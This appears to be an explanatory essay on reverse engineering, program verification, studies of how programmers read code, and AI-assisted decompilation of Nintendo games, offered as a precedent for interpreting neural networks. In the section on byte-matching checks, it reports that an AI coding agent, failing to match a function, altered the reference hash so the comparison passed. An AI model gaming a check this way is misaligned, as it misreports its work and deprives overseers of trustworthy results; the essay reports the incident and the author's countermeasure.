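# Software reverse engineering and program verification as precedents for understanding large systems

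## What does it mean to understand a program someone else wrote?

Software reverse engineering means finding out what a program does, and how, from the program itself. Program verification means showing, by mathematical proof or automatic checking, that a program does what it should. Engineers have practised both for decades, often because a program's author had left, kept the source code secret, or meant harm. The first tools for turning finished programs back into readable source code date from the 1960s, when people wanted to move software from one kind of computer to another (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, 2026). Security analysts now use later tools of this kind on malware, and maintainers use them on old systems whose source code is missing.

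Programmers write and read most programs as source code, which is text in a language such as C. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor carries out, and customers usually get only the binary. Decompilation goes the other way, from binary to readable source code.

### Five lines of C

Here is a complete function, a small piece of program that takes some values and gives one back:

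```c
/* Position halfway between two others, rounded down. */
unsigned midpoint(unsigned low, unsigned high)
{
    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

This code comes from *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022), a Microsoft blog post by the Windows engineer Raymond Chen, with new names and a comment. Programs that look things up in sorted lists often need code like this. They use binary search, which checks the middle entry, decides which half must hold the answer, and repeats. The word `unsigned` marks a whole number that cannot be negative, here one that takes up 32 bits.

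For an ordinary PC processor running Linux, a compiler set to optimise turns the function into six bytes. They stand on the left, with a readable rendering on the right:

```
8D 04 37    lea  eax, [rdi + rsi]
D1 E8       shr  eax, 1
C3          ret
```

The three-letter names in the first line are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. Godbolt (2025) explains in the post *Addressing the adding situation* that the caller leaves the two inputs in a pair of registers and expects the answer in `eax`. The instruction `lea` is meant to calculate memory addresses, but compilers also use it for addition because it can put the sum of two registers into a third. Then `shr` shifts every bit one place to the right, which halves the number and drops the remainder, much as deleting the last digit of 347 divides it by ten. Finally, `ret` returns control to the caller.

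Those six bytes do everything the five lines did, but they omit most of what a human reader would want, including the comment. The names may survive in a symbol table, a list that helps programmers debug, but the program runs without it and developers can strip it out before release. Reverse-engineering tools then label each function by its address. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows a program before and after stripping, with function names like `deadlock_search` and `change_victim` replaced by labels like `sub_FFB80`.

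An experienced reader can guess from `shr` that the type was `unsigned`. The instruction fills the empty place on the left with a zero, which suits numbers that are never negative, and the compiler would have used other instructions for signed numbers.

Compilation preserves structure less well. The division has become a shift, and in a larger program the compiler might well have copied these instructions into every caller, leaving no separate function. *When compilers surprise you* (Godbolt, 2025) gives an extreme case. Godbolt wrote a loop that adds up all the whole numbers below some value v, and the compiler clang replaced it with seven instructions and no loop. Godbolt had worked with compilers for more than twenty years but could not see at first what the instructions did. It took several lines of algebra to reduce them to v(v − 1)/2, the schoolbook formula for the sum.

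As for purpose, nothing in the six bytes of `midpoint` shows that the numbers are positions in a list. They could be prices.

Even a skilled reader cannot recover all of this with certainty. Godbolt's *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025) shows four very different routines for adding two numbers, one of which calls itself, that all compile to the same single instruction. No one can tell from that instruction which routine the author wrote. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe compilation as many-to-one for this reason. Shimane and colleagues, who reviewed 405 studies of decompilation, say that it does not generally recover the unique original source. A decompiler that works well instead produces a readable program with the same behaviour.

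### Bugs, tests and proofs

The five lines contain a mistake. A 32-bit unsigned number can be at most 4,294,967,295. The midpoint of 2,147,483,648 and itself should be 2,147,483,648, but the code returns 0 because the sum is one more than 32 bits can hold and wraps round to zero before it is halved. In the machine instructions, `lea` adds at a width of 64 bits, where the sum fits, but the processor discards the upper 32 bits when it writes the result to `eax`.

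Whether this is a bug depends on the function's specification, which is a precise statement of what it should do. A bug is a departure from the specification, written or unwritten. If `midpoint` should return (low + high)/2 rounded down for every pair of unsigned numbers, where "+" means ordinary addition, then it is wrong. The same code is correct if the specification covers only numbers below 2,147,483,648. In the comments on the Microsoft post, one reader argued that the simple version is valid wherever the programmer knows that both numbers are small, and Chen answered that the nasty bugs are in the corner cases. The reader has a point about any one program, but the restriction appears nowhere in the code, so the next programmer to call the function will not know about it.

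A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use. Suppose a server calls `midpoint` to search a sorted list that strangers can upload. If the list has more than about two billion entries, a wrapped midpoint can repeatedly send the search back towards the front, so the server hangs. If the server refuses lists longer than a thousand entries, the bug is still there, but no attacker can trigger it.

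A test runs a program once on an input for which the tester already knows the right answer. For example, `midpoint(4, 10)` should return 7, and it does. The function would pass any number of similar tests. Testing every pair of inputs is impractical because there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need more than 580 years.

A property is one thing that should hold on every run. It usually covers much less than the specification does; an example is that `midpoint` never writes to memory. A proof is an argument that covers all the runs at once. Take the usual repair, `low + (high - low) / 2`, and suppose that callers always put the smaller number first. The subtraction then cannot drop below zero. Half the difference, added to `low`, cannot exceed `high`, so the addition cannot overflow. With no wrapping anywhere, ordinary arithmetic applies:

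low + ⌊(high − low)/2⌋ = ⌊(2·low + high − low)/2⌋ = ⌊(low + high)/2⌋

(The half-brackets mean "rounded down".) That settles some nine billion billion cases in a few lines.

It settles them only if the trusted computing base is right, meaning everything the guarantee depends on that nobody has proved. For the repaired function, this includes the compiler, the processor, and the rules of C as the author of the proof understood them. People do make mistakes about such rules. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contains a binary search that Bentley proved correct and then tested. It computes the middle position by adding the two ends and halving the result. The sum can overflow, an error that went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's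 program. It fails only on lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley was writing.

Bentley's book describes the line as setting the middle position to the average of the two ends. This description holds for mathematical integers but not for computer integers, so the error lay in an unproved assumption about arithmetic. Bloch also got a rule wrong when he first offered a fix for C in the post. The fix relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee, as an engineer at Nokia pointed out.

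### Four achievements

People say that they "understand" a program when they have rebuilt it, explained why it works, proved a property of it, or searched it for flaws. `midpoint` is small enough to show how much these four things differ.

A stranger given the six bytes can write `unsigned f(unsigned a, unsigned b) { return (a + b) >> 1; }`, which compiles to the same bytes. Engineers call this matching decompilation. The reconstruction is exact, so it includes the bug, and the stranger can produce it without knowing that the function belongs to a search or that anything is wrong with it.

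An explanation gives the reason that the code does its job. A binary search, for example, needs a middle position so that it can discard half the list at each step. Bentley and Bloch could have explained this as well as anyone, without looking at the bytes, yet both wrote the bug. An explanation usually covers the normal case, and a reader who has grasped the idea tends to see that idea on the page instead of what the code literally does.

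Proving a property of a program can take almost no insight. Proving that `midpoint` never writes to memory only requires checking its three instructions: `lea` calculates without touching memory, `shr` works on a register, and `ret` only reads the return address. The proof holds for every input, even in the faulty version, but it doesn't show what the function is for. We can also prove that the faulty version never returns more than 2,147,483,647, because `shr` always leaves a zero in the top bit. This property is a symptom of the bug, since the midpoint of two numbers near four billion should be near four billion.

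Even a proof that a program meets its whole specification can leave a person not understanding why the program works. The Microsoft post lists another repair, `(a & b) + (a ^ b) / 2`, which is correct for every pair. Software can check this without a human seeing why it is true. The explanation is that `&` keeps the bits that both numbers have and `^` keeps the bits that only one of them has, so `a + b` equals `2 * (a & b) + (a ^ b)`, and halving that gives the formula.

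Searching for flaws means running the program or examining its text to find errors. Here a crude search does better than two experts did. Just under half of all possible pairs overflow, so a machine that draws pairs at random will hit a wrong answer within a few tries, while a person choosing examples by hand picks small numbers like 4 and 10. The machine needs an oracle, which is a way to detect that the program has gone wrong. Repeating the calculation in 64 bits would work, but a crash detector would not, because `midpoint` returns its wrong answers without crashing. If a search of the repaired version finds nothing, that is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the program is correct for the pairs it didn't try.

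In practice, doing one of the four helps with the others. An analyst who can explain a program knows better where to search, and a failed proof often leads directly to a bug. But a claim to have done one is not evidence of having done the other three.

### From six bytes to forty million lines

People who study neural networks look to this record because a trained network also runs well while nobody can read it. It is a very long list of numbers without names or comments. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compared those numbers to a program binary. He compared mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, to reverse engineering. Part of the appeal is that reverse engineers can understand a program without listing what it does on every possible input, which nobody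 could do. The code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them, and a person can read it. Olah granted that the largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but pointed out that compiled operating systems are also very large and that people often manage to understand them eventually.

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware, and everything else depends on it. Kernels vary greatly in size. seL4, which researchers have proved to match its specification, has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of source code, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026). Linux had 41,605,120 lines on 1 November 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). About 31.4 million of those were code, and the rest were comments and blank lines. Somebody who read one line a second, day and night, would finish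 seL4 in around three hours and Linux in nearly sixteen months.

seL4 and Linux do different jobs, so the comparison is rough. seL4 leaves out file systems, networking and device drivers, which its users have to build on top. The Linux figure includes drivers for a vast range of hardware, most of which any one computer lacks. Size still matters, because the number of bugs grows with the number of lines. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, an unverified program as long as seL4 would have a few dozen bugs at most, and Linux would have tens of thousands. Heiser allows for improvements in programming since the rule appeared, but still expects thousands of bugs in a mainstream system.

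Linux was once as small as seL4 is now. It began in 1991 with about 10,000 lines of code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux was announced by Linus Torvalds 35 years ago today*. During the merge window for version 7.4, when maintainers accept new work for the next release, it grew by nearly half a million lines, about forty times the size of seL4. *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI* (Wallen, 2026) reports that Torvalds, who still leads the project, attributed most of the surge to AI.

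## How do programmers make sense of a large codebase they did not write?

Professional programmers spend more than half their working time trying to understand what software does. In *Measuring program comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues followed professionals at work and sorted their activity into navigation, editing, comprehension and other. Comprehension took about 58% of the time on average. Earlier studies had put the share at up to half, but most of them had few participants or took place in a controlled setting. They also looked only at what people did inside their programming tools, while the professionals in the field study often left those tools for web browsers and document editors. The 58% includes time spent misreading code, so it doesn't measure how well the programmers understood it.

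Researchers have been trying since the 1970s to find out what goes on in that time. They often ask programmers to think aloud while working. The recordings take so long to analyse that most of these studies have only a handful of participants.

### Guessing first or reading first

Ruven Brooks proposed in 1983 that programmers understand a program from the top down. As Tiemens (1989) describes the theory in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, a reader forms a hypothesis about the whole program almost at once, sometimes from its name alone. If the program produces invoices, the reader expects it to read in orders and total them. The reader makes narrower guesses until one is specific enough to check against the code, then looks for beacons, which are details that indicate a familiar operation. A pair of loops with a comparison and a swap inside, for example, suggests sorting. The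 reader has understood the program completely when the code supports every hypothesis and the hypotheses explain all of the code.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995) compared six models of this kind in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* and reported that Brooks's evidence was self-observation. Susan Wiedenbeck later tested whether beacons exist by having people memorise a program after a brief look. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others. Novices recalled only 13% of the beacon lines but 30% of the others, partly because they remembered the start of the program best and many beacons came later. Experts evidently notice these lines, but a memory test can't show that they had a hypothesis before they looked.

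If Brooks was right, this way of reading has a built-in weakness. Tiemens points out that people can rarely think of many alternative explanations, so they keep trying to fit the code to the one they have. Someone who sees a program print numbers in ascending order will keep believing that it sorts them, even after failing to find the code that does the sorting. Such a reader would easily miss Bentley's faulty midpoint.

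Pennington (1986) came to nearly the opposite view in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, after testing 80 professional programmers. Half worked in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, the two most widely used languages of the time. They studied each 15-line fragment of code for four and a half minutes, then answered yes-or-no questions from memory. One fragment went through a list of clients and calculated the average size of their orders.

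| What the question was about | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single operation | Does the order total start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow (the order in which statements run) | Does the client count include the last record? | 21% |
| Data flow (which values affect which) | Does the client count affect the average? | 28% |
| Program state | Does the record number have a known value at the exit? | 30% |
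| Function | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

Guessing would get half of these questions wrong, so a 34% error rate is a poor result for knowing what a 15-line fragment achieves. Pennington also showed the programmers single lines and asked whether each came from the fragment. They recognised a line about a tenth of a second faster when they had just seen another line from the same loop or sequence than when they had just seen a line that served the same purpose in a different block. The effect was more than twice as large among the readers who had understood the most. Pennington concluded that readers understand code from the bottom up, following the order of execution first and working out the purpose later.

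Fifteen lines without context give a reader little to guess from, which biases the test against Brooks's theory. So Pennington brought back 40 of the programmers, the best and worst scorers, and gave them a 200-line program, from a Chicago firm, that tracked cables and the space for them in a building. After 45 minutes of study they again did best on control flow. In their written summaries, 57% of the statements described procedures and only 13% described what the program was for. After they had then spent up to half an hour changing the program, they did best on data flow and function, and worse on control flow.

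Pennington explains the change with two mental models: a program model of the code's loops, files and searches, and a situation model, which forms slowly, of what the code is about, in this case cables that take up space. The extra time may account for some of the change, but the change was stronger among programmers who had to talk while they worked, so Pennington thinks the task itself mattered. Even at the end, the programmers made many mistakes, but they were answering without the listing, and on the job they could have looked things up. Pennington was more worried that some of them seemed confident in their wrong answers, though the study did not measure confidence.

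In Stanley Letovsky's model, programmers can work from the code up to its purpose or from the purpose down to the code, depending on which they expect to teach them more. They can also continue with gaps in their understanding, such as a purpose they have not yet matched to any code. *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987) draws on recordings of professionals thinking aloud, containing many questions and conjectures. Letovsky sorted the conjectures by whether they concerned what something is, why it is there, or how the program achieves a goal. For example, a programmer who finds a variable that counts changes might guess what it holds, then why anyone would want the count.

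Von Mayrhauser and Vans combine these pieces into an integrated model, based on watching people work with large programs, which they define as more than 40,000 lines. The programmers kept switching between reading from the top and reading from the bottom. For example, someone reading line by line might spot a swap, guess that the code sorts something, jump ahead to look for the rest of the sort, run into code that makes no sense, and go back to reading line by line. Programmers can read from the top when the type of program is familiar, and they read from the bottom when it isn't. This is probably the most realistic of the models, but it is also the hardest to refute because it permits almost any order of events, and the evidence for it comes from observation rather than controlled experiments.

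### How much do they read?

All of these models describe how someone might come to understand a whole program, but a maintainer usually wants to change only one thing.

In *Mental models and software maintenance*, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987, usually cited as Littman et al.) videotaped ten experienced professional programmers as they extended a personnel database, a Fortran program of about 250 lines. Some read systematically, tracing the data through the program until they knew how the parts affected one another. Others read as needed, studying only the places they expected to change. The systematic readers produced changes that worked, but the as-needed readers did not, having missed interactions between distant parts of the program.

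The programmers chose their own strategies, so the people who read everything may have been more careful programmers to begin with, which could explain this striking result. A sample of ten is too small to settle the question.

There is better evidence for the mechanism. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, asked six professionals to add a command that would restore deleted records to a personnel database of about 300 lines. Three finished within the allotted 90 minutes. One of the six used the existing delete routine as a template and came to this line:

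```fortran
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

The documentation described `NCHNGE` as the number of changes made to the database in the current session. The programmer wondered aloud whether restoring a record was a change, decided that it was, and copied the line that added one to the count. But the program used the count only to decide whether to save the database at the end of the session. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so the new routine should have subtracted one. As written, it makes the program save when nothing has changed. One line in the main routine would have made this clear, but the programmer wasn't looking there.

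Another line in the delete routine set a variable called `IREC` to zero. `IREC` normally holds the position of the current record, or zero if there is no such record. Four of the six programmers visibly had trouble with this line. One followed the variable through the program and found that the search routine reuses the last position if the user asks for the same name twice, so the zero stops it from finding the deleted record. A more experienced programmer immediately decided that the line was there because a deleted record has no position. This explanation fitted the documentation but was wrong, and the resulting program searched the database unnecessarily.

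Both errors only waste time. Letovsky and Soloway trace the trouble to documentation that gave each variable's role (what it holds) but not its goal (why the program needs it), although some participants thought this documentation was better than average. They also found code that had no effect, which none of the programmers who studied the program in detail had noticed. Because readers assume every line is there for a reason, maintainers add code and seldom remove any, and the program gets harder to understand with each change.

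Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, found that experienced programmers read only part of a program, despite the risk of such mistakes. They gave twelve programmers a 636-line text formatter in Pascal and asked each to make one change, such as adding boldface or centring the page headers. Nobody read systematically. On average, participants looked at a fifth of the procedures, which held less than a third of the lines, and nobody looked at much more than half the code. About a quarter of the procedures never came to a participant's attention, even as names in other code. They generally did well but missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson believe the participants would have spotted most of these at once if they could have run the program.

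The experimenters attributed the difference from the earlier study to program size, since a longer program takes more effort to read. But size can't fully explain the difference, because the program was only about two and a half times as long. The set-up also discouraged browsing, because the experimenters told participants to work efficiently and handed over one piece of code or documentation at a time. Participants complained about the effort of switching between pieces, although they also said that they had worked in their normal way.

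How a programmer studies a codebase also depends on the task. For *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, Singer and Lethbridge followed one engineer for two years after he joined a large telecommunications company. To fix bugs, he learned only what the current problem required, and tended to forget it when he moved on. To add a feature, he tried to understand how the whole system fitted together, so that the new feature would not interfere with the old ones. He read documents, asked people and wrote up his own analysis. Singer and Lethbridge regard neither strategy as better. They argue that it makes little sense to try to understand all the source code of a system with millions of lines for routine maintenance under time pressure.

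One engineer is thin evidence, but the distinction helps explain the disagreement. Restoring deleted records is a new feature that depends on what several other routines do, so systematic reading should help with it. The two findings are compatible. Reading everything probably does prevent mistakes, but programmers mostly don't do it because it would take too long. Linux is about 65,000 times as long as the text formatter. In a system that size, programmers can use the strategy that did best on 250 lines only within a small part of the code. Even the engineer who covered the whole system learned its architecture rather than tracing every value through millions of lines.

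Laboratory experiments have rarely used large codebases. Among the experiments that von Mayrhauser and Vans tabulated, only one used a program of more than 40,000 lines, and two used programs of between 900 and 40,000. They warn that results from small programs may not apply to large ones.

### What readers rely on when they skip the code

Programmers who read only a third of a program have to learn about the rest from other sources. The participants in Koenemann and Robertson's experiment mostly treated documentation as a last resort, and many said they had come across useless documentation before. The exception was charts showing where each procedure belongs, which they used early on to find their way around the program. The telecommunications engineer consulted documents and colleagues much more when adding features than when fixing bugs. Experiments in which each participant works alone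 give little evidence of how much programmers in general rely on their colleagues.

Participants understood the code mainly through its names. The text formatter's procedures had clipped names like `getcmd`, for "get command", which participants decoded easily. After coming across `putfoot`, which prints the foot of each page, several guessed that there must be a `puthead`. One explained that "you like to believe other programmers are rational". The guess was right, and it saved them from reading code to find out what `puthead` was for. Participants traced the execution of a piece of code in detail only twice across all four tasks.

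Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to measure how much such aids help. Some experiments on naming conventions and comments found them useful, some found them harmful, and others found little effect. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study*, from 2026, suggests one reason. The length of a method (a named unit of code, like a function) correlates strongly with the measures that earlier studies used for how hard code is to understand. Comments also tend to appear in code that is long, complex and hard to read. In a comparison that ignores length, comments could therefore appear to make code harder to understand, when in fact somebody added them because the code was already difficult.

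Von Mayrhauser and Vans report, citing work by Soloway, Adelson and Ehrlich, that experts do much better on code that follows the usual patterns than on code that breaks them. Unconventional algorithms are much harder to follow, even for experts. A reader who skips most of a program assumes that its author followed convention and chose accurate names. Reverse engineers who start from a stripped binary can't make that assumption, because the binary has lost its names.

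## Can a compiled program be turned back into complete source code?

A decompiler can automatically turn a stripped binary into readable C, although the result has placeholder names and often some passages that will not compile. Hobbyists have gone further by hand, rewriting whole video games in C so exactly that the code compiles to the original game, byte for byte. Neither method recovers the text that the original programmers wrote.

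### From bytes to readable C

Two widely used decompilers are Hex-Rays, a commercial product from 2007, and Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released as open source in 2019. Both work in stages. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces this design to research by Cifuentes in the 1990s, which was modeled on the stages of a compiler.

A decompiler must first separate code from data. A binary contains text and tables of addresses as well as instructions, and the same bytes can be valid as code or as data. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, an account of reconstructing the Game Boy Advance game *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, illustrates this with a table that includes the four bytes `28 00 00 08`. Read as data, lowest byte first, they are the address 08000028. Read as code, they are two valid instructions, which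 copy one register to another and then shift the copy right by 32 places. Compilers often put such a table in the middle of a function. A decompiler that doesn't recognise the table treats it as instructions, and the later stages try to translate those meaningless instructions into C.

No algorithm can correctly separate code from data in every program for ordinary PC processors, according to *XDA* (2020). The paper gives examples of Ghidra missing a whole function and another tool misreading a table as instructions. *B-Side* (2024) points out that modern tools can still handle most executables, because the popular compilers GCC and LLVM keep code and data apart and leave information in the binary that helps tools find where functions begin.

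Finding the functions can still take work. The first tool the *Klonoa* developer tried found 93. Ghidra found about 300 more, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped bring the total to 663. The game reaches about a fifth of its functions only by looking up their addresses in tables as it runs, so no call instruction contains their addresses.

The next stage works out the order in which the instructions can run, then expresses all the jumps as `if` statements and loops. *No More Gotos* (2017) explains that most decompilers do this by looking for familiar patterns. Where no pattern fits, they write a `goto`, a bare jump to another line, which is hard for a reader to follow. Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, give an example, with the original on the left:

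```c
if (a && b)              if (a && b) {
    puts("1");               puts("1");
puts("2");                   puts("2");
if (b)                       goto B;
    puts("3");           }
return 0;                puts("2");
                         if (b) {
                         B:  puts("3");
                         }
                         return 0;
```

If `a` and `b` are both true, the program doesn't need to test `b` again, so the compiler copied the middle line and added a jump past the test. The code on the right describes the optimised program accurately, but nobody would have written it. Basque and colleagues found that compiler optimisations are the main cause of these unwanted jumps, and built a decompiler that reverses such optimisations when GCC makes them. *No More Gotos* presents a decompiler that never writes `goto`. Its output is tidier but not always closer to the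 source, because programmers do use `goto`. Version 6.1 of the Linux kernel contains 3,754 of them.

The decompiler also has to infer variables and their types. A register doesn't mark its contents as a number or an address, so the decompiler can only infer this from how the program uses them. *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025) reports that Hex-Rays often labels addresses and structures (groups of related values, such as a customer's name and balance) as plain 64-bit integers, which an analyst has to correct by hand. The source might contain `customer->balance`, but the compiled program keeps only the balance's distance from the start of the structure. Hex-Rays would print something like `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, meaning the four bytes stored 40 bytes after the address in `a1`.

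Finally, the decompiler prints C. Where it has not worked something out, it uses a placeholder such as `undefined4`, for an unknown type four bytes long. The placeholder shows the analyst what is missing, but a compiler may reject it. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, tried to recompile decompiled versions of 291 functions from open-source libraries. 75% of Ghidra's versions and 81% of Hex-Rays's compiled. The rates fell to 30% and 23% on 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, which relied on types specific to their projects. Almost all of Ghidra's library versions that compiled, covering 74% of the library functions, also behaved like the original on every input in the test.

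Compilation removes comments, most names, and macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands before it does anything else. Nintendo 64 games build lists of graphics commands with macros that use other macros, and the compiler then rearranges the expanded code, so the original macros are very hard to work out. Malware authors often make recovery harder still by writing programs to frustrate decompilers.

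### Rebuilding a program byte for byte

Matching decompilation, which reproduces the original bytes exactly, requires the original compiler, or one that behaves identically, with the same settings. Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* describes how the compiler and settings were identified for *Snowboard Kids 2*. Patterns in the instructions suggested GCC 2.7.2, and the rest was mostly guesswork, helped by the settings other projects had found for similar games. Another game, *Klonoa*, came out in July 2001, which ruled out two popular compilers released later. The developer decompiling it tried the most common remaining compiler and kept it when simple functions matched.

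The team then splits the program into functions. Functions not yet rewritten in C stay in assembly, the readable form of machine instructions, and the build combines them with the finished C code. The team can therefore build the whole game from the start of the project while contributors replace one function at a time.

Here is one small function from *Snowboard Kids 2*, with an explanation of each instruction:

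```
      addiu  sp, sp, -24       make room on the stack
      sw     ra, 16(sp)        save the return address
      lh     a0, 0(a0)         load a signed 16-bit number from memory
      slti   v0, a0, 4         v0 = 1 if the number is below 4, else 0
      bnel   v0, zero, next    if v0 is 1, run the next line, then jump
      addiu  a0, zero, 4       replace the number with 4
next: jal    func_80057564     call another function with the number
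      nop                      do nothing
      lw     ra, 16(sp)        restore the return address
      jr     ra                return
      addiu  sp, sp, 24        give back the stack space
```

The function loads a number, raises it to four if it is lower, and passes it on. Suppose that a contributor gets this right but declares the number as unsigned. The compiler will then load it with the instruction `lhu` instead of `lh`, producing the bytes `94 84 00 00` where the original has `84 84 00 00`. The mismatch shows the contributor where to look, and the letter `u` suggests what to change. Lewis's version uses `s16`, a signed 16-bit number:

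```c
void func_800B0858(s16 *arg0) {
    if (*arg0 < 4) {
        func_80057564(4);
    } else {
        func_80057564(*arg0);
    }
}
```

This code compiles to the original bytes, so the function is finished. Lewis points out that we still don't know what the function is for or why the number must be at least four.

Longer functions take many more rounds. The order of two statements, or an extra variable, can change which register the compiler uses. Contributors sometimes run a permuter, a program that makes small random changes to the C and keeps those that improve the match. Lewis found that the permuter could complete a nearly finished function, but it also produced contorted code that no programmer would write. Claude then imitated this code, so Lewis stopped using the permuter.

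A script can easily compare bytes, and tangOS decomps, a group that runs such projects, notes that this lets them report progress as a percentage. The comparison is also a complete check of behaviour, because identical instructions and data do the same thing on every input, including those no tester would think of. Bi, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Echo* that no general procedure can decide whether two different programs behave alike. Byte comparison avoids this problem by rejecting everything that isn't identical, including a lot of correct C. This strictness lets a project accept a function from a stranger without trusting them, a convenience that researchers who study neural networks lack.

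The check has loopholes. When contributors compare one function at a time, they usually ignore the addresses of other functions, so C that calls the wrong function can pass. tangOS decomps uses an extra tool to catch this, and comparing the complete game would also reveal it. Contributors can also cheat by pasting the original assembly into their C. Claude once failed to match a function and changed the reference hash, a short fingerprint of the original game, to make the comparison pass. Lewis had to discard all the work that followed, and now blocks agents from editing the hash.

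### The finished games

Speedrunners, who race to finish games, started the *Super Mario 64* project hoping to find exploits in the code, according to Zelda Dungeon's *Ocarina of Time Fully Reverse Engineered into Modern Computer Code*. The work took two years and ended in 2019. The project's page, n64decomp's *Super Mario 64*, lists five releases of the game that can be rebuilt from the source code.

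Decompiling *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* took dozens of people nearly two years, according to VGC's *Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled* (2021). They started with a version whose debugging commands made the work easier, and for a time doubted that they would match every function. The same group began decompiling *Majora's Mask* in March 2021 and finished the US version in December 2024, Nintendo Life reports. For the last six months, the work had been in the high 90s in percent completion, according to Android Authority's *Goodbye, emulators* (2024).

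The last functions to be matched are often the longest. tangOS decomps has matched about 98% of the functions in *Super Mario 64 DS* but only about 91% of the bytes, so the unfinished functions are on average nearly five times as long as the finished ones.

The project to decompile *Snowboard Kids 2*, a game with a few thousand functions, shows how much AI agents can speed up this work. Lewis began in September 2024, and at first chose functions by hand and asked agents for help when stuck. Later, Lewis let Claude work through functions unattended, sometimes for more than eight hours. Lewis reports in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that this produced more progress in three weeks than the previous three months had. The comparison somewhat overstates the speedup, because the agent started with the easiest functions.

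The matched share of the code grew from about 25% to 58%. *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* reports that it reached around 75% after Lewis began giving Claude functions that resembled finished ones. Progress then leveled off with 157 functions left, and 124 still remained when Lewis wrote the post. Claude tended to give up on functions of more than 1,000 instructions. It also failed for months to match an 86-instruction function that Lewis knew computed an inverse square root.

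Volunteers finished decompiling the game in 2026 with the help of newer models. Lewis found OpenAI's Codex the most effective model on the last ten functions, after dismissing an earlier version as disappointing. Lewis still credits the community more than any model. The project took about as long as the decompilation of *Ocarina of Time* with far fewer people, but the games differ too much for this to show how much labour the agents saved.

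### What a full match leaves undone

In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis says that a complete match does not mean anyone fully understands the source. Many functions still have names that a tool generated from their addresses. Many structures need tidying, and the graphics and sound are mostly unexplained blocks of data. Some functions match only because Lewis inserted assembly to force a value into a particular register. The game would run just as well without these insertions, but it would no longer match.

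The other teams had similar lists of unfinished work. The *Ocarina of Time* group still had to rename and reorganise the code and write documentation. The *Majora's Mask* group had to replace "fake matches", C code that compiles to the right bytes but that the original programmers would not have written. Lewis judges that ugly code that compiles to the right bytes is little better than the original assembly for someone who wants to understand or change a game.

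Some of the discoveries came from this later work. While documenting the cheat codes in *Snowboard Kids 2*, Lewis found one that nobody had known about. In *Klonoa*, Claude Code found a minigame that had stayed hidden for 25 years. Players can reach it only by holding Up while they open the screen for clearing saved data, then pressing Select. The *Klonoa* project had matched 51% of the game's code when this find was reported. By November 2026, Read Only Memo, a newsletter about running old games, listed it as finished.

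### Running a program without reading it

People who only want to play an old game on a new computer can avoid most of this work. They usually use an emulator, which imitates the old console while the game runs. Static recompilation instead translates the game's instructions ahead of time, so that an ordinary compiler can build a program for the new machine. The best-known tool for this, N64 Recompiled, writes its translation in C, but the C doesn't make the code's purpose clear. The comparison in the function above would become something like `v0 = a0 < 4;`, without anyone having worked out why the number is four.

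Android Authority reports that static recompilation can produce a working version in days or weeks, but that the unreadable code makes modifications harder. A developer who has worked on both recompiled and decompiled ports of *Star Fox 64* partly disagrees. In notes that Read Only Memo reproduces, the developer says the recompiled version is easy to mod, although its memory layout complicates some changes, while the decompiled version is hard to mod cleanly. The sound also worked immediately in the recompiled version but needed repairs in the decompiled one. The decompiled version was better for debugging and preservation.

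Static recompilation lets people preserve a program's behaviour, and even improve its graphics, with little idea of how most of it works. Lewis did not technically need the full match to make a recompiled version of *Snowboard Kids 2*, and finished the match mainly out of interest.

### The dispute over AI-written projects

Hobbyists disagree about whether AI-written code belongs in these projects. The newsletter Read Only Memo lists games that people have adapted for PCs, with those its writer considers "vibe coded" (largely written by AI) at the bottom without links. The writer objects that AI companies built their models on stolen creative work, and that demand from AI has made computer hardware too expensive. Skilled programmers have also told the writer that nobody will be able to maintain such ports, and that the ports will contribute nothing to other projects. Some developers advertise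 that they didn't use AI. The makers of a *Donkey Kong 64* port said that they relied on years of experience with the game and not on "AI vibe coding", according to Time Extension's *Play Donkey Kong 64 Like Never Before* (2026).

Others embrace AI tools. In *A New Nintendo Native PC Port Is Now Out, Super Smash Bros*, De Meo reports on a port generated entirely by AI. Lewis argues that agents make it easier for newcomers to start. Large projects now depend less on the spare time of a few experts and more on access to good models.

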